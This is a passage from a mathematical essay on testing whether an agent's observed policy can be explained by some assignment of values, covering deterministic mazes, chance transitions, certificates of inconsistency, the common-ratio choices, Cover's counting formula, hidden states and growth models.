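Suppose every action has a certain result, every terminal state has a positive value, and $0 < \gamma < 1$. Let $g(s)$ be the terminal state that the policy reaches from $s$, and $d(s)$ the number of steps it takes to get there. For a terminal state $g$ itself, $g(g) = g$ and $d(g) = 0$. Following the policy from $s$ is then worth

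$$\gamma^{d(s)}\,u(g(s)).$$

A policy that loops forever from $s$ never reaches a terminal state, so its value at $s$ is 0. If the agent could have reached a terminal state from $s$, it could have had a positive value instead, so the policy fails the test. For example, a guard who walks around a ring of corridors forever, past an open exit with a positive value, fails. If the agent can't reach a terminal state from $s$, its value there is 0 whatever it does, so the observer can leave $s$ out of the test.

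For the remaining states, it is easier to measure the terminal values in steps. Define

$$w(g) = \frac{\ln u(g)}{\ln(1/\gamma)}, \qquad \text{so that } u(g) = \gamma^{-w(g)}.$$

The value of following the policy from $s$ becomes $\gamma^{-(w(g(s)) - d(s))}$, which increases with $w(g(s)) - d(s)$. On this logarithmic scale, discounting subtracts one unit per step. For example, with $\gamma = 0.9$, doubling an exit's value raises its $w$ by about 6.6, so the agent should be willing to walk up to six extra steps to reach it.

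Now suppose the agent departs from the policy once, by going from $s$ to some other successor $s'$, and then follows the policy again. It reaches $g(s')$ after $1 + d(s')$ steps. This is no improvement if

$$w(g(s)) - w(g(s')) \;\ge\; d(s) - 1 - d(s').$$

The policy is optimal exactly when no single departure from it, at any state and to any successor, improves the return. The policy's own values then satisfy the Bellman equation, which has only one solution when rewards are discounted.

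The inequalities for single steps also take care of longer departures. Along any path of $n$ steps from $s$ to a terminal state $h$, we can add up the inequalities for the individual moves. All the intermediate terms cancel, which leaves

$$w(g(s)) - w(h) \;\ge\; d(s) - n.$$

If $h$ is the terminal state that the policy reaches, the left-hand side is 0 and the inequality becomes $d(s) \le n$. The policy must therefore take a shortest path, which is Ngo's first check. For this check, the observer needs to store only one destination and one distance for each state, not the full record of path lengths.

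The observer must now check whether any numbers $w$ satisfy all the inequalities. To do this, the observer draws a graph of the terminal states, with an arrow from $g(s)$ to $g(s')$ for each inequality, and labels the arrow with the number $d(s) - 1 - d(s')$. A solution exists exactly when no cycle in this graph has a positive sum. If we add up the inequalities around a cycle, each $w$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the left-hand side is 0 and the sum on the right can't be positive. Conversely, if no cycle has a positive sum, we can reuse the longest-route construction from the comparison graph, with totals instead of numbers of arrows. Let $w(X)$ be the largest total on any route that starts at $X$, counting the route with no arrows as 0. This is finite because going around a cycle never increases the total.

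The Bellman–Ford algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths, does this calculation. It starts with $w = 0$ everywhere and goes through all the arrows in repeated rounds. Whenever the number on an arrow from X to Y is larger than $w(X) - w(Y)$, it raises $w(X)$ just enough to satisfy the inequality. If there are $m$ terminal states and no positive cycle, nothing changes after $m - 1$ rounds, so a change in round $m$ proves that the policy fails.

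The discount factor $\gamma$ does not appear in the inequalities. If some values explain the policy for one $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, then some values explain it for every $\gamma$ in that range, so we can't infer how patient the agent is from its choices.

### Gold and silver

Consider an agent in a maze with two exits, gold and silver. At each of three forks it can take a one-way corridor to either exit, and the corridors have different lengths:

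| Fork | Choice | Alternative | Condition on $w(\text{gold}) - w(\text{silver})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | gold in 5 steps | silver in 2 steps | at least 3 |
| Second | silver in 2 steps | gold in 6 steps | at most 4 |
| Third | silver in 3 steps | gold in 2 steps | at most −1 |

The first two choices are consistent, because any gap between 3 and 4 explains both. With $\gamma = 0.9$, gold is worth between 1.37 and 1.52 times as much as silver. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it is worth between 8 and 16 times as much. If delay made no difference, the two choices would contradict each other, since the agent preferred gold at one fork and silver at the other.

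The third choice contradicts the first. At the first fork the agent walked three extra steps for gold, and at the third it walked one extra step to avoid gold. In the graph, the arrow from gold to silver is labeled 3 and the arrow from silver to gold is labeled 1, so the labels around the cycle sum to 4. The algorithm would keep raising the two values in turn without ever satisfying both inequalities. With only the first two choices, the labels are 3 and −4, and the algorithm stops at $w(\text{gold}) = 3$ and $w(\text{silver}) = 0$.

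With two exits, a consistent agent goes to gold if the extra distance is below some threshold and to silver if it is above. Suppose there are ten forks, each with a different extra distance to gold. Of the 1,024 possible policies, only 11 pass, one for each place where the threshold can fall. An agent that tossed a coin at each fork would pass about 1% of the time.

Constant values are a real explanation in this test, unlike in the earlier ones, because most policies don't fit them. An agent that values gold and silver equally should always take the nearer exit. With a single exit, the values can't differ, but the agent can still fail the test by taking a detour. An observer who wants non-constant values can usually raise one value slightly without changing any choice.

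### When pairwise checks miss a contradiction

An optimal policy passes Ngo's three checks, apart from choices between tied options. But a policy can pass all three and still not be optimal for any values. Suppose the maze also has a bronze exit, and the agent makes these choices at four forks:

| Choice | Alternative | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| gold in 5 steps | silver in 2 steps | $w(\text{gold}) - w(\text{silver}) \ge 3$ |
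| silver in 5 steps | bronze in 2 steps | $w(\text{silver}) - w(\text{bronze}) \ge 3$ |
| gold in 3 steps | bronze in 2 steps | $w(\text{gold}) - w(\text{bronze}) \ge 1$ |
| bronze in 2 steps | gold in 6 steps | $w(\text{gold}) - w(\text{bronze}) \le 4$ |

Each corridor is the only way to its exit from the fork, so the agent always takes the shortest path. Each pair of exits has a suitable threshold, and the pairs give a consistent ranking of gold, silver and bronze. But the first two choices imply that gold is worth at least six steps more than bronze, while the last implies that it is worth at most four more. The cycle from gold to silver to bronze and back has a sum of $3 + 3 - 4 = 2$, so the policy fails. The third check would be sufficient only if it tested whether the sizes of the thresholds are consistent, as well as their order.

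The exact test can be stated without a graph. In any set of choices where the agent accepts and rejects each exit equally often, the values cancel, so the total length of the chosen routes must not exceed that of the rejected routes. The choices that form the cycle fail this test because the agent walked $5 + 5 + 2 = 12$ steps, while the routes it rejected total $2 + 2 + 6 = 10$.

Economists have similar tests for choices over time. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) gives a condition for consumers with a constant discount rate, which also compares the summed time periods on the two sides of a sequence of observations. The most similar test concerns choices between dated rewards, such as a larger sum next month and a smaller one tomorrow. In *Revealed time preference*, Dziewulski (2018) characterises when a finite number of such choices fit the common models of discounted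 utility. His conditions compare the distributions of the observed rewards and delays, whereas in the maze the observer has to infer the ranking of the exits from the agent's choices.

*Aggregating time preferences with decreasing impatience* (2016) restates Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein's axioms for preferences over dated outcomes. Under one axiom, a positive outcome is better the sooner it arrives, but the date of an outcome worth zero does not matter. The step-count test assumes the same about positive exits and an endless walk worth 0. However, the discount rate in Fishburn and Rubinstein's discounted utility can change with the delay, while the step-count test requires a constant rate.

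This matters for agents that are more impatient about the near future than the distant future. Suppose an agent chooses gold in 7 steps over silver in 5, but silver in 1 step over gold in 2. The first choice requires a gap of at least 2 and the second a gap of at most 1, so the agent fails the test. If an exit's value is instead multiplied by $1/(1+t)$, where $t$ is the number of steps to reach it, both choices are optimal when gold is worth 1.4 times as much as silver. People often choose this way between money now and money later. Such an agent values the exits consistently, but it would set out for a distant gold exit and then turn aside if its route passed close to silver.

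### A and B with a payoff for staying

Ngo's alternative, in which only staying in place has a payoff, makes it possible to apply the step-count test to A and B. Let $u(A)$ be the value of staying in A forever and $u(B)$ the value of staying in B forever, both positive, and convert them to $w(A)$ and $w(B)$ as before. An agent that settles in its current state needs no steps to get there, and one that settles in the other state needs one. The conditions for the four policies are:

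| In A | In B | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| stay | stay | $w(A)$ and $w(B)$ differ by at most 1 |
| move | stay | $w(B) - w(A) \ge 1$ |
| stay | move | $w(A) - w(B) \ge 1$ |
| move | move | none possible |

Only the policy that always moves fails. The policy that always stays failed the successor test, but here it can be explained by neither state being enough better than the other to justify a move. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent in A should stay unless B is worth at least 11% more. The results differ because an agent that receives payoffs only for staying gives up one payoff whenever it moves, while an agent with state payoffs gives up nothing.

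The last policy fails only under the assumption that the values are positive. If staying had a negative payoff in both states, moving forever would be optimal, because the agent would avoid every loss. Similarly, the guard who never takes the exit may be avoiding something bad behind it. An observer who allows negative values can explain any endless walk by assuming that the agent dislikes every exit within reach. That explanation fails only if the agent takes one of those exits from another state where it could also have kept walking forever.

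## What chance transitions add

When an action can lead to more than one state, the agent is choosing a lottery that gives each possible next state some probability. The comparison graph cannot represent this choice, because the expected value of a lottery depends on the values of several states at once. But each choice still implies an inequality in the values, and a linear program can decide whether all the inequalities have a common solution.

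### Choices as linear inequalities

In state $s$ the policy takes the action $\pi(s)$ instead of some other action $a$. The choice is strictly better if the values satisfy

$$\sum_{s'} \bigl[P(s' \mid s,\pi(s)) - P(s' \mid s,a)\bigr]\,V(s') > 0,$$

and weakly better if $\ge$ replaces $>$. The weak inequalities for all states and actions are the ones in Ng and Russell's matrix condition.

The numbers in brackets form a difference vector $d$ with one entry for each state. An entry is positive if the policy's action is more likely than the alternative to lead to that state, and negative if it is less likely. The entries sum to 0 because each lottery's probabilities sum to 1. If both actions are deterministic, the vector has a 1 for the chosen state, a −1 for the rejected one and 0 everywhere else, so it represents an arrow in the comparison graph.

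With chance transitions, the coefficients on the state values can be fractions. Suppose an agent could go to X for certain, but takes a path that leads to Y with probability 0.7 and to Z with probability 0.3. Its choice implies that $0.7\,V(Y) + 0.3\,V(Z) > V(X)$. If Y is worth 1 and Z is worth 0, X must be worth less than 0.7, though it may still be worth more than Z.

To test for strict values, the observer looks for the largest number $\varepsilon$ such that

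$$d_i \cdot V \ge \varepsilon \text{ for every comparison } i, \qquad 0 \le V(s) \le 1 \text{ for every state } s.$$

The limits on $V$ don't affect which policies can be explained, because adding a constant to all values or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change any choice. Strict values exist exactly when the largest $\varepsilon$ is positive.

A second program handles the weak test. Under the same limits, the observer requires every $d_i \cdot V$ to be at least 0 and maximises their sum. If the maximum is positive, some weak values make at least one choice strictly better than an alternative. If the maximum is 0, all weak values make every choice a tie, and the observer only has to check whether the equations $d_i \cdot V = 0$ have a non-constant solution. With $n$ states and $k$ actions in each, each program has $n(k-1)$ comparisons.

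### Certificates of inconsistency

A linear program that finds no strict values is not a very illuminating explanation of what is wrong with a policy. There is a better one. Suppose the observer finds weights $\lambda_i \ge 0$, not all zero, such that

$$\sum_i \lambda_i d_i = 0.$$

Then $\sum_i \lambda_i (d_i \cdot V) = 0$ for every $V$. Strict values would make each $d_i \cdot V$ positive, and therefore the weighted sum too, so no strict values exist. The weights are a certificate of inconsistency, which can be checked by confirming that $\sum_i \lambda_i d_i = 0$.

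A certificate also has a behavioural meaning. Suppose we pick one of the comparisons at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights, and put the agent in that situation. Its next state has the same probability distribution whether it takes the option it chose or the one it rejected, so no value function can make the chosen options better on average.

Paul Gordan's 1873 theorem guarantees that a certificate exists whenever no strict values exist. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Motzkin transposition theorem* gives it in matrix form. For any matrix $A$, either $Ax = 0$ has a solution with non-negative entries that are not all zero, or $A^{T}y$ has only positive entries for some $y$, but not both. If the difference vectors are the columns of $A$, then $x$ contains the weights and $y$ contains the values.

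The proof uses the weighted averages of the difference vectors, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. If one of these averages is the zero vector, its weights are a certificate. Otherwise, let $p$ be the average closest to zero. Setting $V = p$ gives strict values, because $d_i \cdot p \ge |p|^2 > 0$ for every comparison. If $d_i \cdot p$ were smaller than $|p|^2$ for some $i$, a small step from $p$ towards $d_i$ would give an average closer to zero, which contradicts the choice of $p$.

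For the weak test, a companion result by Erich Stiemke shows that some weak values explain at least one choice if and only if no certificate gives a positive weight to every comparison. Geometrically, the condition for a non-trivial weak solution is that the origin is not an inner point of the set of weighted averages (Dines, 1936). If the observer first fixes the value of one state at 0, "non-trivial" means non-constant.

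When every action has only one possible result, every certificate is a sum of weighted cycles. Each difference vector is then an arrow from one state to another, and the vectors cancel only if the total weight of the arrows leaving each state equals the total weight of those entering it. Any arrow of positive weight therefore leads to a state that another such arrow leaves. Since there are finitely many states, following these arrows eventually leads back to a state already visited, which completes a cycle. Subtracting the smallest weight on the cycle from all its arrows leaves either nothing or a certificate with fewer arrows of positive weight, and repeating this eventually removes all the weight. Conversely, any cycle is a certificate with a weight of 1 on each arrow. The food trader's three trades form such a cycle, since together they bring in a carrot, a pizza and a cookie and give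 up the same three foods.

### Choosing a coin flip

Chance can produce a contradiction within a single decision. Suppose an agent can go to x, go to y, or flip a coin that sends it to one or the other, and it flips the coin. Then

$$\tfrac12 V(x) + \tfrac12 V(y) \ge V(x) \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12 V(x) + \tfrac12 V(y) \ge V(y),$$

so $V(x) = V(y)$. The certificate gives a weight of 1 to both comparisons. The coin's bias makes no difference as long as both results are possible.

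If the process ends at x or y, this environment is a tree with one decision. Every deterministic policy passes in a tree where each action has only one possible result. Xu suspected, without working it out, that the same would hold with chance transitions. The coin flip is a counterexample. It fails the strict successor test, and it fails the final-value test because x and y are the only final states.

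The result for trees still holds if no two actions in the same state share a successor. For the successor test, the observer gives a value of 1 to every state that the policy's action can lead to and 0 to the rest. The policy's action then has an expected value of 1 and every other action 0. For the final-value test, the observer again works upwards from the end and adds a constant to all the terminal states below the policy's action. This raises that action's expected value by the constant and leaves the others unchanged.

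A value function can sometimes explain a choice even when the chosen and rejected actions can lead to the same state. An agent that flips a coin between x and y when its only alternative is to go to x passes the test, because it may prefer y. In any single decision, some values make the chosen action strictly better than every rejected one unless a mixture of the rejected actions gives the same next-state probabilities as the chosen action.

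Some people do prefer a coin toss to either of its outcomes. A parent with one sweet and two children may think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the sweet to either child. Values that depend only on who gets the sweet can't express this preference. The parent's choice becomes optimal if the final state also records whether there was a toss, but then the observer has again added history to the state.

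### The common-ratio choices

In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported a set of choices that many people make but that no assignment of values to the outcomes can explain. In one problem, 80% of 95 respondents preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000. In another, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. If the same people answered both problems, at least 45% made both choices.

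As an environment, this has two decision states and three terminal states, worth $V(0)$, $V(3{,}000)$ and $V(4{,}000)$. No path returns to an earlier state. The two difference vectors for the majority choices are:

| Choice | $V(0)$ | $V(3{,}000)$ | $V(4{,}000)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain, not an 80% chance of 4,000 | −0.2 | 1 | −0.8 |
| 20% chance of 4,000, not a 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.2 |

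One quarter of the first row plus the second row is zero in every column, so the weights 1/4 and 1 form a certificate.

Setting $V(0) = 0$ and $V(4{,}000) = 1$ gives the same result, because the first choice requires $V(3{,}000)$ to be more than 0.8 and the second requires it to be less. Two of the four possible policies pass strictly, one choosing the more likely prize both times and the other choosing the larger prize both times. The other two fit only if $V(3{,}000)$ is exactly 0.8, which makes both choices ties.

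The ranking of the outcomes cannot reveal this contradiction. Everyone can agree that 4,000 is better than 3,000 and 3,000 better than nothing, and each choice is sensible on its own. When actions had certain results and delay did not matter, the order of the values was all that counted. Here the observer also needs to know how large one difference in value is compared with another:

$$\frac{V(3{,}000) - V(0)}{V(4{,}000) - V(0)}.$$

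Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function* calls this pattern the common-ratio effect, because the ratio between the two chances of winning is 4 to 5 in both problems. Kahneman and Tversky explained it by assuming that people replace each probability with a decision weight. For example, suppose the weights are 1 for certainty, 0.6 for 80%, 0.29 for 25% and 0.26 for 20%. Then both majority choices are optimal if 3,000 is worth between 60% and about 90% of 4,000. Such people have consistent values, but they don't combine them with probabilities the way the successor test requires.

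Kahneman and Tversky also tried a two-stage version. Before the game began, the player chose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. The first stage then ended the game with nothing 75% of the time, and otherwise the player received the chosen option. Overall, the choice was between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, as in the second problem, yet 78% of 141 respondents chose the 3,000. They seem to have ignored the first stage, which was the same for both options, and ignoring it is correct in the successor test.

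### Noise that the agent cannot avoid

The first stage of that game is an example of noise that doesn't depend on the agent's action. In general, suppose that in state $s$ chance takes over with probability $\eta_s < 1$ and sends the agent to a state drawn from some distribution $N_s$, whatever it was trying to do:

$$P(s' \mid s,a) = (1-\eta_s)\,P_0(s' \mid s,a) + \eta_s\,N_s(s').$$

Here $P_0$ contains the probabilities without the noise. When the observer subtracts the lottery for one action from the lottery for another, the noise cancels:

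$$d = (1-\eta_s)\,d_0.$$

The inequality therefore keeps its direction, and the same values satisfy it. Any certificate remains valid once the observer divides each weight by $1-\eta_s$. So a policy passes the successor test with the noise if and only if it passes without the noise.

The door that sticks is an example of this. An agent that tries to leave A fails one time in five, and an agent that tries to stay in A always stays. We can therefore treat chance as keeping the agent in A one time in five whatever it does. The inequality for moving from A becomes $0.8\,[V(B) - V(A)] > 0$, which has the same solutions as before.

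Noise does matter if it depends on the action. Consider an agent on an icy grid that slips to the left or to the right of its intended direction, each with probability 0.1. If it goes north when it could have gone east, its choice implies

$$0.7\,V(\text{north}) + 0.1\,V(\text{west}) > 0.7\,V(\text{east}) + 0.1\,V(\text{south}).$$

The agent may avoid going east because it might slip south, even if the square to the east is the best of the four.

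Common noise can also change which policies pass the final-value test, because it affects how much an agent gains by reaching the right state early. In the environment with A and B, with ten moves and a policy that may depend on the time, half of the 1,048,576 policies pass when there is no noise, because the agent can wait until the last move to go to the better state. Suppose instead that every attempt to leave either state fails one time in five. If B is worth 1 at the end and A is worth 0, an agent with one move left can expect 1 in B but only 0.8 in A. It should therefore be in B before the last move, and by the same reasoning before every earlier one. The only two policies that pass are the one that always heads for B and the one that always heads for A. The possibility of failure gives the agent a reason to move early, as a discount factor would.

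### Counting consistent policies

Thomas Cover found a formula that gives the number of policies that pass when all choices are between two lotteries. Let $N$ be the number of choices. Since only differences in value matter, the observer can fix the value of one outcome at 0, which leaves $d$ unknown values, one fewer than the number of outcomes. The difference vectors are in general position if any $d$ of them are linearly independent. Cover, in *Geometrical and Statistical Properties of Systems of Linear Inequalities* (1965), proved that the number of consistent ways to make the $N$ choices is then

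$$C(N,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N-1}{i}.$$

Cover and Efron (1967), in *Geometrical Probability and Random Points on a Hypersphere*, trace the underlying geometry to Ludwig Schläfli in the nineteenth century.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a proof that works by adding one choice at a time. In terms of values, each choice draws a plane through the space of possible values, with one answer optimal on one side and the other answer on the other. The planes divide the space into regions, and each region corresponds to one consistent policy. A new plane splits some regions in two. The number it splits equals the number of regions that the old planes make inside the new plane, which has one dimension fewer. Therefore

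$$C(N+1,d) = C(N,d) + C(N,d-1),$$

and since a single choice always has two consistent answers, repeating this step gives the formula.

In an environment with $n$ states and two actions in each, there are $n$ choices and $n-1$ unknown values. The formula gives $2^n - 2$, so all but two of the $2^n$ policies pass strictly. A direct argument gives the same count. In general position, $n$ vectors in $n-1$ dimensions satisfy only one linear relation, up to scale, and all its coefficients are non-zero. Reversing a choice reverses the sign of its vector. The relation is a certificate only if all its coefficients have the same sign, which happens for exactly two policies, one the opposite of the other in every state. In the environment with A and B, these are always staying and always moving.

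Passing the test in such an environment is therefore almost worthless as evidence. It becomes informative when the agent makes many choices that involve few outcomes. The table compares several cases, all in general position:

| Binary choices | Outcomes | Policies | Pass strictly | Chance of passing by coin toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 | 1,022 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 3 | 1,024 | 20 | 2% |
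| 18 | 10 | 262,144 | 131,072 | 50% |
| 45 | 10 | about 35 trillion | about 448 million | 0.0013% |

With three outcomes, there are two unknown values. Each of the ten choices corresponds to a line through the origin of a plane, and the ten lines divide the plane into 20 sectors. If the observer also assumes that more money is better, only the relative value of the middle prize remains unknown, and at most 11 policies pass. This is the same number as in the maze with ten forks and two exits, where the policy also depended on a single threshold.

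Exactly half of the policies pass whenever there are twice as many choices as unknown values, as in the third row. Cover called this number of choices the natural separating capacity. The last row has 45 choices, the number of pairs among ten items, and about one policy in 79,000 passes. In the deterministic case, where each choice was between two of the items themselves, only $10!$ policies passed, or about one in 9.7 million. Fewer passed because the arrows between items are not in general position, which can only reduce the number of regions.

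Cover counted the rankings of several points that a linear function can produce. His result implies that values can explain only 12 of the 24 possible rankings of four lotteries over three outcomes, when the lotteries are in general position. Values can explain every ranking of such lotteries once there are at least as many outcomes as lotteries. This condition always holds without chance, because each option is then a single outcome with its own value. An agent could therefore rank the outcomes in any order, and only a cycle could count against explaining its choices by values.

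### Where the agent ends up in the long run

The successor test compares only the next states. If the agent cares about where it eventually ends up, and delay costs nothing, the payoff-free Bellman equation applies. For a policy that attains the maximum, it requires

$$V(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\,V(s')$$

in every state. An agent that follows one policy forever in a finite environment sooner or later enters a set of states that it never leaves and in which it keeps returning to every state. Such a final set may be a single terminal state or a loop. The values must be constant on each final set, by the same argument from the lowest value that made all values equal in an environment where the agent can get anywhere.

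Outside the final sets, each value is an average. Let $c_k$ be the value on final set $k$, and $h_k(s)$ the probability that the agent ends up there if it starts in $s$. Then

$$V(s) = \sum_k h_k(s)\,c_k.$$

This follows because the expected value of the next state equals the value of the current state, so the expected value after any number of steps equals it too. After enough steps, the agent is almost certainly in one of the final sets.

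The observer can therefore choose only one number for each final set. Every rejected action $a$ then gives an inequality in those numbers:

$$\sum_k \Bigl[h_k(s) - \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,h_k(s')\Bigr]\,c_k \ge 0.$$

If a policy has only one final set, all values are equal and the policy fails the test. This always happens when noise can carry the agent from any state to any other.

As an example, take an agent in a building with two rooms and two terminal exits, gold and silver. In the first room it takes an action that leads to gold or to the second room, each with probability 1/2. In the second room it takes an action that leads to silver with probability 1/3 and back to the first room with probability 2/3. The probabilities of ending at gold satisfy

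$$h(1) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 h(2), \qquad h(2) = \tfrac23 h(1),$$

so $h(1) = 3/4$ and $h(2) = 1/2$.

Now suppose each room also has a chute that leads to gold 60% of the time and to silver otherwise, and the agent never uses it. In the first room, the agent has a 75% chance of gold without the chute, so refusing it is optimal only if gold is at least as good as silver. In the second room, the agent has only a 50% chance of gold without the chute, so refusing it is optimal only if silver is at least as good as gold. Both refusals are optimal only if gold and silver have the same value, so the policy fails. It would pass the successor test strictly, because that test allows the rooms themselves to have high values.

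As with the guard in the ring of corridors, the equation permits a positive value for a loop that never leads to a payoff. If only exits can have payoffs, the observer must set the value of every other final set to 0. If the policy still satisfies all the inequalities and no exit has a negative value, the policy is optimal.

With a discount factor, the observer weights each exit's value by the expected discount on arriving there instead of the probability of ending there. For a given $\gamma$, the inequalities remain linear in the exit values. But the step-count test no longer works, because taking logarithms doesn't separate a sum of several exit values.

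Chance can even reveal something about the agent's patience, which the choices in the deterministic maze could not. Suppose the agent takes silver in one step over gold in two. At another fork, it takes a corridor that leads in one step to gold with probability 0.8, and otherwise to a dead end worth 0, when it could have had silver in one step. These choices require

$$u(\text{silver}) \ge \gamma\,u(\text{gold}) \quad\text{and}\quad 0.8\,u(\text{gold}) \ge u(\text{silver}).$$

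If gold has a positive value, $\gamma$ can be at most 0.8. The agent would rather take a 20% risk of losing the gold than settle for silver, but it would rather take silver than wait one more step for gold. So one step of delay is at least as bad for the agent as a 20% risk of losing the gold.

### Unknown transition probabilities

Wentworth considered an observer who doesn't know the transition probabilities, and asked whether any would make a given set of values fit. Without further restrictions, some always do. For example, if every action leaves the agent in its current state, the payoff-free equation becomes $V(s) = V(s)$, which any table of values satisfies.

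Any policy also passes the test if the observer can choose which transitions to assume. The observer picks two states, X and Y, and assumes that the policy's action always leads to X while every other action leads to Y. Then $V(X) = 1$ and $V(Y) = 0$ make the policy strictly optimal. An agent with a clear goal could therefore follow any policy, given suitable beliefs about the transitions.

The test regains some force if the observer knows which next states are possible for each action, but not how likely they are. Given some values, the observer can make the chosen action look as good as possible by putting nearly all its probability on its best successor, and make each rejected action look bad by putting nearly all of its probability on its worst. A policy therefore passes strictly exactly when some values satisfy

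$$\max_{s' \text{ possible under } \pi(s)} V(s') \;>\; \min_{s' \text{ possible under } a} V(s')$$

for every state $s$ and every rejected action $a$. Once again, only the order of the values matters.

The coin flip between x and y still fails, because it can only lead to x or y, and neither can be worth more than both. The common-ratio choices now pass, because a respondent who believed the 80% chance was really 70% could make both choices if 3,000 were worth 0.75. In the extreme case where every action might lead to every state, any policy passes with any non-constant values.

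Between these cases, the observer might know each probability to within a few percentage points. If the values are fixed, the most favourable probabilities are still easy to find. Finding the values and probabilities together is harder because the inequalities then contain products of the two unknowns and are no longer linear.

### Hidden states

In all these tests, the agent knows which state it is in. Wentworth's proof fails without this assumption, because the agent must then act on its beliefs about the state. Wentworth mentions two further complications: the agent may use the environment to store information for later, and one would ideally derive both its probabilities and its values from its behaviour.

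The environment with A and B shows why the usual test goes wrong. Suppose an agent has one move left, cannot tell A from B, and is 90% sure that it is in A. If it wants to end in B, it should move. An observer who can see the state will find that it moves from A when it is in A, and from B when it is in B. The two difference vectors cancel, and the agent appears to contradict itself. But the agent made only one choice, and its inequality is a weighted average of the other two:

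$$0.9\,[V(B) - V(A)] + 0.1\,[V(A) - V(B)] = 0.8\,[V(B) - V(A)] > 0.$$

If the observer knows what the agent can observe and what it believed at the start, the final-value test can still be used in a modified form. The policy now assigns an action to each history of observations. For any such policy, the expected final value is the sum of the final values, each weighted by the probability of its state. Comparing the policy with any alternative therefore still gives a linear inequality, and Gordan's theorem applies as before. However, the observer can no longer assign one value to each earlier state and work with those values.

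The problem is harder when the observer doesn't know what the agent knew. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (de Oliveira and Lamba, 2025) gives a test for this case, but reverses what is known and unknown. The observer knows the payoff of every sequence of actions for each possible hidden fact about the world, but not the agent's initial beliefs or what the agent learned along the way. A sequence of actions passes if, for some initial beliefs and some information, an optimal strategy would produce it with positive probability.

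In one example, a chief executive can invest one unit in a project and then another. If she makes both investments, the project yields a net gain of 2 in good conditions and a net loss of 2 in bad ones. If she invests once and pulls back, she loses 1 either way. Pulling back looks incompetent because doing nothing would always have been better, but she may have had good news before the first investment and bad news after it.

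The other main example is a firm that can bet on one of two technologies. The right bet pays 5 and the wrong one pays 3, and waiting multiplies either payoff by $\delta$. The firm can get at most $5\delta$ by waiting, while tossing a coin and betting at once gives it an expected payoff of 4 whichever technology is better. Waiting can therefore be rational only if $\delta \ge 4/5$. If so, a firm that initially considers both technologies equally promising and expects to learn which is better has a good reason to wait.

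The coin toss in this argument is what de Oliveira and Lamba call a deviation rule, which replaces the actions an agent was going to take with others. The rule may use only the actions up to the present, since the agent may not yet know what it will do later. For example, the chief executive can't follow a rule to stay out only when she will later pull back. She would have to stay out every time she was going to invest, which would miss the gain in good conditions. By the paper's main theorem, a sequence of actions fails the test exactly when some deviation rule improves on it whatever the hidden fact is and never makes any other sequence worse.

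A single deviation rule therefore proves that no beliefs or information can explain the behaviour, just as a certificate, which is a single set of weights, proves that no strict values can.

Data on many agents make the test stricter. A single executive who invests and then pulls back may be rational, but de Oliveira and Lamba find that at most two thirds of a large group facing the same decision can rationally do so. Each executive who pulls back loses 1 and each who continues gains at most 2, so investing is worthwhile on average only if at most two executives pull back for each one who continues. In *Revealed Information*, Doval, Eilat and colleagues (2024) study a related problem in which the observer knows an agent's payoffs, its initial beliefs and how often it takes each action, and looks for information that would explain those frequencies.

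De Oliveira and Lamba's model assumes that what the agent learns can't depend on what it does. This is restrictive for an agent moving through an environment, which might well go from A to B just to look around and then return. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-stage Games*, extend the result to information that depends on earlier actions.

Behavior can fail these tests because the observer knows the payoffs. De Oliveira and Lamba say that some restriction on preferences is necessary, since they place none on information. A coherence test starts without known payoffs, so it would need a different restriction. Deb and Renou, in *Dynamic Choice and Common Learning*, leave preferences, initial beliefs, information and changes in the hidden state unknown. They instead assume that several agents learn from the same information about a state with two possible values, so the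 agents' choices must fit one common history of beliefs. Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki (2019), in *Dynamic Random Utility*, let an agent's utilities change at random over time in any way, and show that this still implies testable restrictions across periods, beyond those within each period. Their test uses choice probabilities, which an observer can estimate only from many similar people or many repetitions, not from a single deterministic policy.

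## Continuous states and concave payoffs

The earlier tests can reject a policy because they restrict where payoffs occur. Economic growth theory, which studies how an economy should divide its output between consumption and investment, lets payoffs depend on actions but restricts the shape of the payoff function.

In a growth model, the state $x$ is usually a stock of capital, or a list of several stocks. It can be any point in a compact convex set, which is a closed and bounded set that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The interval from 0 to 1 is the simplest example. Choosing an action means choosing the next state, so a policy is a function $h$ that takes each state $x$ to the next state $h(x)$. The payoff $U(x,y)$ is the benefit of this period's consumption if the economy starts with $x$ and leaves $y$ for the next period. The Bellman equation is

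$$V(x) = \max_y\,[\,U(x,y) + \gamma V(y)\,].$$

For simplicity, we assume that the agent can move from any state to any other. Growth models usually limit its choices to a convex set of pairs $(x,y)$, but this restriction does not change the main argument.

### Diminishing returns

If $U$ could be any function, an observer could explain any policy $h$ by setting $U(x,y) = -(y-h(x))^2$. Growth theorists therefore require $U$ to be continuous and concave. Concavity means that the payoff from the average of two moves is at least the average of their payoffs, which expresses diminishing returns.

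Requiring a concave payoff excludes the penalty for the logistic map $h(x) = 4x(1-x)$. The policy moves from 0 to 0 and from 1 to 0, and both moves have a payoff of 0. The average of these two moves, from ½ to 0, has a payoff of −1 because $h(\tfrac12) = 1$. If the payoff were concave, this move's payoff would be at least 0, the average of the other two. Some other payoff might still explain the policy.

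The value function must also be strictly concave, so that a state halfway between two others is worth more than the average of their values. This requirement replaces the earlier one that the value function not be constant.

The logistic map is a hard case because it is chaotic. Small differences between starting states double at each step on average, so a difference of one part in a thousand becomes large after about ten steps. One might expect an agent with diminishing returns to smooth out the map's swings.

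### Strong discounting permits almost any policy

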